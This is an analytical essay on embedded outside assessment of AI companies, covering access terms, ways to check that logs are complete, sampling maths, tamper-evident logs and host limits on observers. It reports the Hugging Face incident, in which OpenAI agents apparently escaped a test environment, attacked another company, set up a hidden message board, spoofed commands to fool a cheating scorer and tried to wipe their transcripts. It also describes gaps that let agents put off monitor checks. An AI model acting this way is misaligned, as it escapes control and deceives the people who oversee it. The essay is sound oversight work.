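With a fixed period, both sides know what they are committing to, and a nervous host may accept observers for three weeks when it would refuse them for a year. But nobody knows how long the work will take until the observers understand the systems. Transluce's six weeks start in early December and include Christmas and New Year, when fewer people will be around to answer questions or approve requests.

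The parties can instead agree that the assessment ends when the observers have completed certain tests or answered each question to an agreed level of confidence. They can also set a maximum length to reassure the host that the observers will eventually leave. This arrangement suits a first assessment of an unfamiliar system, but the two sides may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, and the host usually has a stronger incentive to conclude that it is.

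Continuous assessment has precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the regulator of national banks keeps staff permanently at banks with over $500 billion in assets. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to this kind of bank supervision.

The main argument for assessing AI companies continuously is that their systems change quickly. During METR's pilot, Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left subagents (agents that another agent starts) unmonitored. The quick fix is to the company's credit, but a configuration could also get worse within a day, and observers who have left can't tell whether a fix has lasted.

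Continuous presence is expensive, and few organisations have people qualified to provide it. Observers may also grow too close to the staff they see every day. Charnock et al. would reduce this risk by having colleagues of the observers who are not embedded review the findings. Their preference for continuous assessment still seems right for monitoring and permissions, which change constantly. For things that change more slowly, such as a company's rules on who may approve a deployment, a visit every few months might work nearly as well.

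Unless observers are always there, the agreement has to settle when they come:

- **At the host's invitation.** This is easy to arrange, and useful for trying out a new kind of assessment. But a host may issue more invitations when it expects good results.
- **On a schedule.** Regular visits allow comparison over time and show whether the host fixed earlier problems. The host also has time to tidy up.
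- **After a defined event.** A serious incident, a much more capable model or a change in agents' permissions brings the observers in when risk has changed. They usually depend on the host to tell them that it has happened.
- **Unannounced.** Food, drug and nuclear inspectors all make surprise visits, which give a better view of ordinary conditions. At an AI company, vetting and equipping the observers can take long enough to spoil the surprise.

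Event-based clauses tend to fail because their definitions let the host decide which incidents count as serious. They work better when they name events that leave a dated record, such as the first internal use of a new model or a change to the monitoring rules, and set a deadline for notification. Observers should also be able to check the host's incident log at their next visit, because otherwise the host could ignore a trigger without anyone finding out.

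Surprise visits become more practical if the host first does the slow work of vetting a pool of observers, issuing their devices and agreeing on the rooms they may enter, leaving only the date unknown. Surprise adds little where the host could not easily change the evidence even with notice.

### Hosts' reasons for narrow access, and the safeguards that answer them

Many of the remaining clauses exist because hosts worry about what observers will learn. These worries are mostly legitimate, but it is worth asking whether each one calls for narrower access or only for more careful handling of the information.

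Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. Observers may learn how engineers solve problems as well as what is in the files, and they could take this knowledge to a competitor. Employees could do the same, and Charnock and colleagues point out that sufficiently restricted observers might in some respects pose less risk than employees.

A common restriction is a cooling-off period, during which an observer may not take certain jobs. Some senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. The rule discourages examiners from going easy on a future employer, but it doesn't prevent them from taking one bank's secrets to another. For observers at an AI company, the period would have to cover jobs at competitors to protect the company's secrets, and jobs at the company itself to protect the observers' impartiality.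 A long ban on both would leave AI safety researchers with few places to work, and could make observers very hard to recruit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols.

Security is a stronger reason for caution. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its public infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the damage from a leak by limiting what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. But these incidents are mainly a reason to avoid sending secrets to an evaluator's computers, and a weak reason to show less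 to someone who works in the host's office on the host's laptop.

Other fields have ways to let outsiders read confidential material without taking it away. In patent lawsuits, experts inspect source code on the other side's secured computer. They cannot remove copies, and every inspection is logged. The European Central Bank requires banks to give its inspectors secured office space in a lockable room. International nuclear inspectors go only to agreed "strategic points" in a facility, and the state may send someone with them.

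Company laptops and activity logs let the host see which files observers open and which searches they run, and so work out what the observers suspect. An agreement could restrict those logs to a security team separate from the teams under assessment, and let that team read them only when it suspects misuse. The observers' notes need similar protection. Charnock and colleagues mention having lawyers review the notes or placing them in escrow with a third party, and warn that excessive control over notes can undermine an assessment's independence. The location of the observers' desks also matters, because a locked room on another floor would keep them from overhearing secrets but would also limit useful conversations.

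Vetting is another reasonable safeguard that a host can misuse. OpenAI must review and approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. States likewise have to consent to individual nuclear inspectors. If the agreement doesn't list the grounds for rejection, the host could reject a researcher for having criticised it. The agreement should limit those grounds, set a deadline for the decision and require the host to give a reason. If the evaluator has extra people vetted at the start, a late rejection or an illness won't hold up the work.

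Customers' data is harder to handle when observers are studying how people use a system, because that data is then the evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum letter makes an exception for customers' data, which is sensible in an assessment of internal agents but could remove almost everything the observers need to see in an assessment of usage. Researchers who work with health records face a similar problem, and often solve it by analysing the records inside a secure environment whose staff check the results before anything leaves. A host could let observers run searches in the same way, with names removed, and ask for a customer's permission only when the observers need to read a particular conversation.

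Finally, hosting observers takes staff time. Someone has to prepare devices, supervise access and answer questions, and the engineers who know most about a monitoring system are usually busy running it. Much of this work resembles hiring a new employee, and standard contracts would reduce the legal part. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a dedicated liaison. A good liaison saves everybody time, but observers should be able to put questions to other staff too, or they will learn only what the liaison knows and chooses to pass on.

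### Further requests and exit

No agreement can list everything observers will need, because their purpose is to find things they did not expect. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed to two additional visits so that METR and Redwood Research could clear up questions about earlier versions of their report. The extra visits were useful, but they depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

Transluce can request more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Refusing therefore has some downside for OpenAI, though OpenAI doesn't need any particular justification to refuse. Under the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend, OpenAI would have to grant the request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason. Those terms are clearly better for observers, but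 they help little without a deadline for the host to respond. In a six-week assessment, a host that takes two weeks to answer a request can use up a third of the time without refusing anything.

The agreement should also protect observers who do what it permits. Trying to defeat a company's security controls could expose them to legal claims, so Charnock and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a contractual promise that the host will not take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. This is another reason to define the scope carefully, since observers may avoid the most revealing tests if they cannot be sure that the promise covers those tests.

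Hosts may want a right to withdraw before the findings are published. This right makes it easier to agree to a first assessment, but it also lets a host withdraw because it dislikes the result. Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise in which the host can block the findings but the purpose and dates of the assessment still become public, so readers would at least know that an assessment took place and that its findings were not published.

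Observers may have to leave early, for instance if the host keeps refusing them what they need. The agreement should state what they may then publish, who keeps their notes, and what happens to concerns they have raised but not finished investigating. Otherwise they may still be bound by confidentiality after they leave but have no right to publish, because that right covered only a completed report.

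## Checking that the records are complete and true

Most of what embedded observers read is a record that the host's own software produced. Activity can be missing from it because nobody connected a system to the log, because the software failed, or because someone kept the activity out. Some entries may also be false. Observers should estimate the size of both problems before they rely on the contents, and can do so in this order:

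1. List every route by which anyone can use the system.
2. Find a count of activity that the host's logs did not produce.
3. Reconcile that count with the logs.
4. Draw a random sample of records themselves.
5. Add test cases to which they already know the answer.

Reading comes late in the procedure because even a very large sample reveals nothing about activity that never reached the log.

### Routes and independent counts

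An AI company's model usually has many access routes besides the company's public products. Staff may reach it through a coding agent, an internal chat tool or a script. Evaluation software calls it automatically, cloud resellers offer it to their own customers, and a research team may run a copy on its own machines. If observers ask the monitoring team for a list of routes, it will probably name only the ones it monitors. Observers should also ask the engineers who run the servers which machines hold a copy of the model, since each of those machines is a possible route.

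Training runs are easy to leave out of monitoring because people think of them as making a model, not using one. But during reinforcement learning, agents may carry out long tasks with real tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that OpenAI's monitor did not cover these runs at all when testers from METR and Redwood Research began reviewing it in July 2026.

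The second step is to find a count that comes from somewhere else. Several are usually available:

| Count | Who keeps it | What a mismatch can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute hours | The cloud provider, or the team that schedules the machines | A model running on machines that send nothing to the log | Short sessions; use disguised as training |
| Billing | Finance staff, cloud providers and paying customers | Accounts that do not appear in the log | Internal use that nobody pays for |
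| Network traffic | Network or security staff | Requests to a server that logged none | Use by someone working on the server itself |
| Traces in other systems | Owners of code repositories, file stores and mail servers | Actions by agents that appear in no transcript | Answers that a person read and did not save |

The best counts come from someone who would lose money if the counts were wrong. A cloud provider's invoice is fairly good evidence of computing time, because the provider wants payment for all of it and the customer will dispute an overcharge. A company that owns its data centres has no such invoice, so the observers may have to use figures from another department. These are still useful, because a team that wanted to hide something would have to fool that department or get its help. Inspectors from a rival state would want stronger evidence, such as their own taps on the network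 or a re-run of part of the work.

The observers reconcile two counts by converting them to the same unit and asking the host to explain the difference. Suppose the log of a small deployment adds up to 970 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in a month, while the observers estimate about a billion from the machines' running time. The difference might consist of failed requests, repeated requests and the engineers' own tests, and the host should be able to show which. A log that adds up to more than the independent count also needs an explanation, because it may contain duplicated or invented entries.

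Running time gives only a rough estimate of the number of tokens processed, because the rate depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how many requests a machine handles at once. If the conversion has an error of 3%, the observers cannot distinguish a complete log from one that lacks 30 million of the billion tokens, enough for 600 sessions of 50,000 tokens each.

Comparing smaller blocks helps somewhat. If one server handles five million tokens in an hour, 3% of that is only three sessions, so 20 hidden sessions in that hour would stand out. But the month contains 200 blocks of that size, so someone could still hide 600 sessions by hiding three in each. Reconciliation therefore works well for finding an entire route that nobody logs, but poorly for finding a few missing sessions.

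### Drawing the sample and planting test cases

Before the observers choose any records, the host should give them an index of every record's identifier, time and route, but not its contents. The observers keep a copy and then pick entries with their own random numbers. If the host learns the selection while it can still edit the index, it can remove awkward records without leaving a gap.

Observers should report any selected records that the host fails to produce, because even a small number of missing records could include every violation in the sample. If one record in 10,000 contained a violation, a sample of 30,000 would include only about three violations, and all three could be among 40 missing records.

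Observers can use test cases to check both the log and the people or models who read it. To check the log, they send harmless but recognisable sessions through each route and later look for them in the index. If all of 100 planted sessions turn up, the observers can be 95% confident that the log loses fewer than about 3% of sessions like these. The host must not know which accounts the observers are using, or it could take special care to record those sessions.

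To check the readers, observers mix invented violations into the sample and count how many the readers recognise. This gives an often rough estimate of sensitivity. If readers recognise 40 of 50 invented cases, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could reasonably be from 67% to 89%. GovAI adds that such estimates are informative only if the invented attacks resemble real ones, which is hard to judge when nobody has seen many real ones.

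### The chance of finding a violation

Observers can now work out how much a search is worth. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *n*, the number of records the observers read
- *s*, the sensitivity of the readers
- *f*, the share of all activity that violates the rule
- *c*, the share of all activity that the host records
- *m*, the share of violations that the host records

Suppose that *N* sessions take place. Then *fN* of them are violations, and *mfN* of those violations reach the log. The log contains *cN* sessions in total, so the share of logged sessions that are violations is *mfN* divided by *cN*, or *fm/c*. A reader recognises a violation with probability *s*, so a randomly chosen record leads to a recognised violation with probability *sfm/c*. The chance that this happens for none of *n* records is (1 − *sfm/c*)^*n*, and the chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

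P = 1 − (1 − *s f m/c*)^*n*

This assumes that the log is much larger than the sample and that readers make their mistakes independently of one another.

With *n* = 30,000, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 91% if the host records violations as reliably as everything else (*m* = *c*). If violations are only half as likely as other activity to reach the log (*m* = *c*/2), the chance falls to about 70%. If no violations reach the log (*m* = 0), the observers will find none, however many records they read.

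Nobody can measure *m* directly. Planted sessions show how well the host records ordinary use, but people who want to break a rule have a reason to look for a route that isn't logged. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, observers have to state what they assume about *m* and give their reasons.

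If the search finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of violations. Setting the chance of finding none to 5% and solving for the rate gives about 3/(*ns*), because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. In the example, the limit is 3/24,000, or 1 in 8,000. If the true rate in the log were higher, the chance of finding a violation in a sample of this size would have been at least 95%.

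This result is weaker than "we found no violations" sounds. In a log of ten million sessions, a rate of 1 in 8,000 would amount to 1,250 violations. The limit also applies only to logged sessions. If violations are half as likely as other sessions to reach the log, the limit for all activity doubles to 1 in 4,000. And if 1% of activity goes unrecorded and could consist entirely of violations, reading more of the log cannot bring the limit for all activity below 1%. At some point, the observers would learn more by closing gaps in the log than by reading more of it.

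Readers' mistakes are often not independent either. A sensitivity of 80% could mean that readers have an 80% chance of recognising any violation, or that they always recognise four kinds out of five and never recognise the fifth. In the second case, if the violations are all of one kind and each kind is equally likely, the chance of finding one is only about 76%. Reading more would barely raise that chance, so it would be better to use a second reader, human or AI, who is likely to make different mistakes.

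Observers can also find violations with far fewer records by sampling risky routes more heavily. Suppose that all the violations occur on one route that carries 1% of the traffic. The overall violation rate of 1 in 10,000 is then 1 in 100 on that route, and a random sample of 375 of its records gives a 95% chance of finding a violation. A random sample from the whole log would need about 37,500 records to give the same chance. This works only if the observers have listed the route and have some reason to suspect it.

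### The Hugging Face investigation

The best public example of outsiders checking a host's records is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

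The investigators had a set of transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of a single agent, and a copy of an unsanctioned message board that the agents had built in the cache of Artifactory, a store of software packages. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. OpenAI supplied both records, but its transcript software had not produced the board, so the investigators could compare the transcripts with an independent count of messages. Whenever an agent posted a message, the action ought to appear in a transcript.

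By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Anyone reading them would have found plenty of evidence about the attack and might not have noticed that anything was missing. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts.

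Fifteen messages is a very small sample, and OpenAI later found who wrote six of them with a more detailed search. But OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity, so the search for known signs had missed most of it.

This measurement seems to have led OpenAI to share more data. Before the second visit, the investigators had proposed a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the limitations. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because collecting the data would take substantial time. After confirming the 30% figure, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for the board's location. This brought the total to about 1,300.

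The investigators then drew another 100 messages at random. They traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had posted them. For six others, they found only an agent that had probably written the message or a script that had sent it. They could not trace the remaining message. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the uncertainty range is about 86% to 97%.

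Container resets accounted for some of the missing activity. They returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and wiped recent activity from its transcript. Other transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. If these losses were accidental, violations were about as likely to be missing as anything else. But some agents had tried to trigger resets. The investigators found no evidence that any succeeded.

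The comparison could also miss an agent that never used the board, since it would probably appear in neither record. The agents had other channels, including files on outside services, but Wijk and colleagues thought these carried only a small minority of the relevant communication. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of what the agents sent one another through Artifactory. That seemed right to the investigators, but they did not check it carefully.

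#### False entries

On the third visit, the investigators learned that some of the records were false. The agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear evidence of it. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agent then wrote in its reasoning that the spoof had worked.

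The agents, not OpenAI, had falsified these entries. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts to check for cheating. OpenAI gave an attestation (a formal statement that observers may cite) that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that this was wrong.

The 7% figure counts only the transcripts in which the investigators noticed false entries. Each of these contained a few, and all the ones they found were small, obvious tests. An earlier search for deception had missed the technique altogether, and the later search, designed to find tampering, still missed it in the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. More skilful spoofing would have been harder to detect, but the investigators reasoned that if it had occurred, they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality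 as well.

The agents had apparently not tried to falsify their reasoning, which helped readers tell that something was wrong when the reasoning and the recorded action disagreed.

#### Using AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not read them. They used AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the model's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, and turned off the model's cybersecurity filters because they had been blocking the analysis.

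The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages and made some serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One wrote that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

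Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a new kind of conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have. Using another company's model would be an obvious precaution, although the host may refuse to send it the transcripts.

Despite these problems, the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI, and observers elsewhere will often need AI to finish in time too. They can at least plant known cases among the records and measure how many the AI catches. They can also have people read a random sample of the records the AI did not flag, since checking only the flagged ones would not show what it missed.

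### OpenAI's figure of 0.1%

OpenAI said in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside its monitoring. Five months later, investigators examining OpenAI's agents were still missing nearly 10% of the relevant activity after three visits. The figures measure different things, since OpenAI was estimating how much ordinary coding work its monitor could read and the investigators were estimating how much activity survived in transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. But a reader of only the March statement would probably have expected a much more complete record.

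Rein and Kaufman report in their review that 0.8% of traffic from the coding agent Codex was not eligible for monitoring. The monitor also skipped compaction events, in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work. According to Constantin, METR estimated that this left about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. Together, these gaps meant the monitor missed about 11% of Codex traffic in those months, more than a hundred times the share that OpenAI had reported in March.

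The March figure may still have been honest. It may have been correct for its date, or it may have counted a deployment as monitored if the monitor was connected, even if the monitor didn't read every event. OpenAI's staff had also noticed the compaction problem before the review and fixed it while the review was under way. Observers should ask how the host calculated such a figure, and in particular whether it counted the events that the monitor actually read.

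Another flaw could have mattered more, though it would not have changed the percentage much. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could have postponed the check indefinitely by continuing to act. The evaluators could not determine whether any agent had done this. An agent with something to hide would have the most reason to do it, so in the formula *c* could be very high while *m* was close to zero.

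Even if the 0.1% figure for unmonitored traffic is true, that traffic could contain rare violations. If all of it broke a rule, the violation rate across all traffic would be 1 in 1,000, eight times the upper limit that observers could establish for the monitored traffic by reading 30,000 records.

### Continuous monitoring and periodic visits

Whether observers need to be present all the time depends largely on how good the records are. If the host kept a complete and accurate log, observers could come once a quarter and read everything that had happened since their last visit. Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record, with no gaps in which activity could have gone unseen.

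Without such a record, observers learn little from a visit about the weeks before it. Suppose they come for five days in every 90, and the host has an unlogged practice that lasts ten days. If the timing is random, the practice overlaps with the visit about one time in six. If the host knows when the visit will be, it can easily avoid any overlap. Short retention causes a similar problem. A host that deletes its logs after 30 days will have erased two thirds of the record by the time quarterly observers arrive.

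Conclusions also go out of date. Between visits the host may release a new model, rewrite the monitor's instructions, give agents new permissions or open another route. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. For example, an observer might write that a sensitivity of 80% applies only to a particular version of the monitor. For this to work, the host has to tell the observers when it changes the version.

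Continuous presence solves some of these problems but helps less with sampling than one might expect. Observers who read 600 records a week read about as many in a year as observers who read 30,000 in one visit, so they have about the same chance of finding a violation by the end of the year. With the sensitivity and violation rate used above, the weekly readers would take 21 weeks on average to find their first violation. Only an automated monitor that reads everything can be much faster. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person started reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after another two and a half hours.

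Continuous monitoring requires paying permanent staff and running an AI monitor on all traffic, although an AI company probably needs the monitor anyway. Periodic visits need fewer people, but each visit involves reconstructing what happened. In the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. The investigators instead estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock, then checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The AI analysis cost about $300 per transcript. At that price, reading 30,000 equally long transcripts would cost about $9 million, though most records are far shorter.

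Charnock and colleagues regard periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events, as an interim measure that is not equivalent to continuous assessment. Brundage and colleagues would permanently combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. The combination seems better for checking records, because software can compare the log with the independent counts every day and people can come in to investigate mismatches and test the monitor. But these observers need assurance that nobody has edited the log between their visits.

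### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log does not prevent anyone from changing old entries, but it allows observers to notice that someone has. The usual design relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. The method works as follows:

1. For each new entry, the logging software calculates a hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Each hash therefore depends on everything that came before it.
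2. At regular intervals, such as every hour, the host sends the latest hash to the observers, who store it where the host cannot change it.
3. At the next visit, the observers recalculate the hashes from the log and compare them with the ones they stored. If someone has altered, removed or inserted an entry, the hashes from that point on will not match.

The hashes don't reveal what the entries contain, which appeals to the host. Someone other than the host must hold some of the hashes, because a host that kept them all could change an entry and recalculate every later hash.

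This method would have helped with one uncertainty in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the record in any important way, but could not rule it out. A hash of the board's contents from 13 July, stored somewhere the agents could not reach, would have shown whether anything had changed since. Some of the agents had begun to authenticate their own messages, and by the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published keys that others could use to check their signatures.

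Tamper-evident logging would not have exposed the spoofed commands. Those entries were false when the software wrote them, so their hashes would have matched. The method also does not detect activity that never reached the log, or changes made to an entry before the host sends a hash covering it. If the host sends hashes hourly, it has up to an hour to make such changes.

Anyone who controls the logging software can also alter an entry before the software calculates its hash. The agents at OpenAI came close to this when they broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. Rein argues that companies should treat everything an AI agent produces as untrusted input, and should protect the security-critical systems that record and display that output. He notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence because current models are still fairly bad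 at hiding what they do. Observers should not count on this continuing, and should also test the logging software.

Hosts sometimes have to delete records, such as when a customer's contract or a privacy law requires it. They can erase an entry's contents but keep its hash, so that the rest of the log still passes the check. The observers can then see that a record existed but not what it contained. They should ask the host when and why it deleted each record, and compare the number of deletions on each route, since an unusually high number on one could mean that someone is using the deletion rules to hide violations.

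## How hosts limit what observers see, and how to tell

An accurate log helps observers only if they can read it and ask someone what it means. A host can make both difficult without altering any records, by restricting what observers look at, when they see it and which employees they talk to.

Most of these limits have a legitimate reason, and a cautious host may impose the same ones as a host that is hiding something. The symptoms below therefore justify trying the counter-measure, but they don't prove bad faith. Observers can often learn more from how the host reacts to the counter-measure than from the original limit.

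| Limit | Legitimate reason | Symptom | Counter-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Security staff can prepare a few systems properly | Different questions keep leading to the same excluded system | A written list of exclusions, with reasons |
| Host-chosen samples | There is too much material, and some of it is private | The cases are all alike, or all end well | A small random sample for comparison |
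| Advance notice | Vetting, devices and staff time | Many edits and closed tickets just before the visit | Announcing the visit but not the topic |
| Slow answers | Legal review; busy engineers | Awkward questions take much longer than routine ones | A deadline, after which silence counts as refusal |
| Approved lists of staff | Unrelated projects stay confidential | Interviewees keep mentioning colleagues who are not on the list | Names taken from rotas and incident reports |
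| Company presence at interviews | Trade secrets and legal privilege | Different people give the same answer in the same words | Private interviews, or a companion from outside the team |
| No access to internal messaging | Channels mix safety with personal and commercial matters | Documents mention discussions that observers cannot find | Access to incident channels; message counts for the others |
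| Pressure on employees | The host has to enforce confidentiality | Staff stop volunteering information | Written permission to talk, and protection from retaliation |

### Limits on the evidence and its timing

Every assessment has to leave something out, so a narrow scope is hard to object to in principle. According to Constantin, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed", which is a reasonable standard for judging scope. Assessors are unlikely to find such risks if they can see only the systems that the host thought of.

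OpenAI also expects several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. Dividing the work by expertise is sensible, but a fault that lies between two parts could be missed even if each assessor accurately reports that its own part is sound. The host can reduce this risk by letting the assessors compare notes, which their confidentiality agreements would have to permit.

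A host-chosen sample can mislead even when nobody intends it to, as the first set of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation did. Observers should be suspicious of a sample with few or no flaws. Suppose a fifth of a company's internal evaluations are weak. A random sample of 30 would include no weak ones only about once in 800 times. Observers won't know the true share, but they can estimate it by drawing some evaluations at random themselves. If several of theirs are weak and none of the host's are, the host probably picked its best work.

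Charnock and colleagues warn that a host given advance notice may curate its documents or influence how staff behave. Some of this preparation is useful, such as clearing a backlog of alerts, but observers may mistake an unusual week for a normal one. They can check by counting the policy edits, closed tickets and permission changes in the two weeks before the visit and comparing these with an ordinary two weeks. They can also announce the visit but withhold its topic until they arrive, which gives them much of the benefit of a surprise inspection with far less trouble.

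A single slow answer is hard to interpret. The right engineer may be on holiday, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a host that grants new access too quickly may expose sensitive systems without adequate safeguards. A pattern across many requests is more useful. If the host answers questions about its monitoring code within a day but takes two weeks to answer any about one particular incident, observers should ask why, though the reason may only be a pending lawsuit. They will notice the difference only if they have recorded the date of every request and reply.

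### Limits on whom observers can talk to

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's November 2026 programme concerned its rules about contact with staff. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo Research's team may talk to. NPR reports that if someone not on the list approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Von Arx, who criticised the lack of Slack access, also considered this a serious weakness. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers and had no Slack. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September promise an "awkward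 overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees not yet on the list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

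Ahmad's point is fair, but it concerns tools and models, while Von Arx was mostly complaining about access to people. The right to ask for more names helps assessors who already know whom they want to see, but it does little for an employee who wants to raise something quietly, because OpenAI would learn who the employee was before the conversation had properly begun. Such employees are the most likely to know about a problem that nobody put on the agenda.

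OpenAI has a reason for the rule, since an unlisted employee may work on a project that has nothing to do with the assessment. It could instead give all staff a short list of forbidden subjects and let them discuss everything else. If it insists on approving each person, assessors could request ten people at once, so that the request doesn't identify the one who approached them.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable protection against hearsay, because employees can be wrong about their own company. A tip is still valuable if it leads Apollo to a record it can check. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

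Observers can check whether the host's list of approved interviewees is too short, even if they can meet only the people on it. They can ask each interviewee who else knows about the subject, then count how many of those names are missing from the list. They can find more names in on-call rotas, code changes and incident reports. If the list includes the head of monitoring but nobody who answers alerts at night, observers will learn what the policy is but not much about how staff handle those alerts in practice.

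A company representative may sit in on interviews to protect trade secrets or legal privilege, or to reassure a nervous employee, but the employee may still regard the representative as a witness. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees withhold or alter what they tell reviewers for psychological, organisational and legal reasons. If the host insists on attending, it should send someone from outside the interviewee's chain of management. Observers can use accompanied interviews for matters they can verify, such as a demonstration of how an alert reaches a person, and save open questions for private conversations.

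If the host won't open its internal messaging channels to observers, it can at least give them each channel's daily message count, which discloses very little. If a channel about alerts normally carries 200 messages a day but drops to 20 in the week the observers arrive, people have probably moved the conversation elsewhere, unless it was a holiday week.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

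In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also been involved in that investigation, and Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI told reporters its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October, OpenAI called this a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no more specific reason.

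The three researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR but had given no details. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's stated grounds were pretexts. OpenAI has repeatedly denied this, and has also denied abandoning its commitment to safety.

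Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and the two accounts could both be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an evaluator.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An engineer deciding whether to tell an observer about a monitor that keeps failing might have read that a colleague whose job included talking to METR lost that job, by his account because of how he talked to METR. If the engineer doesn't know which rule the colleague broke, the prudent response is to say less or ask a lawyer first. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told three of the company's oversight bodies that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an obvious interest and offered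 no measure of this fear, but one would expect it when people don't know what is allowed.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's staff are not easily silenced. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person who told an observer about a particular failure.

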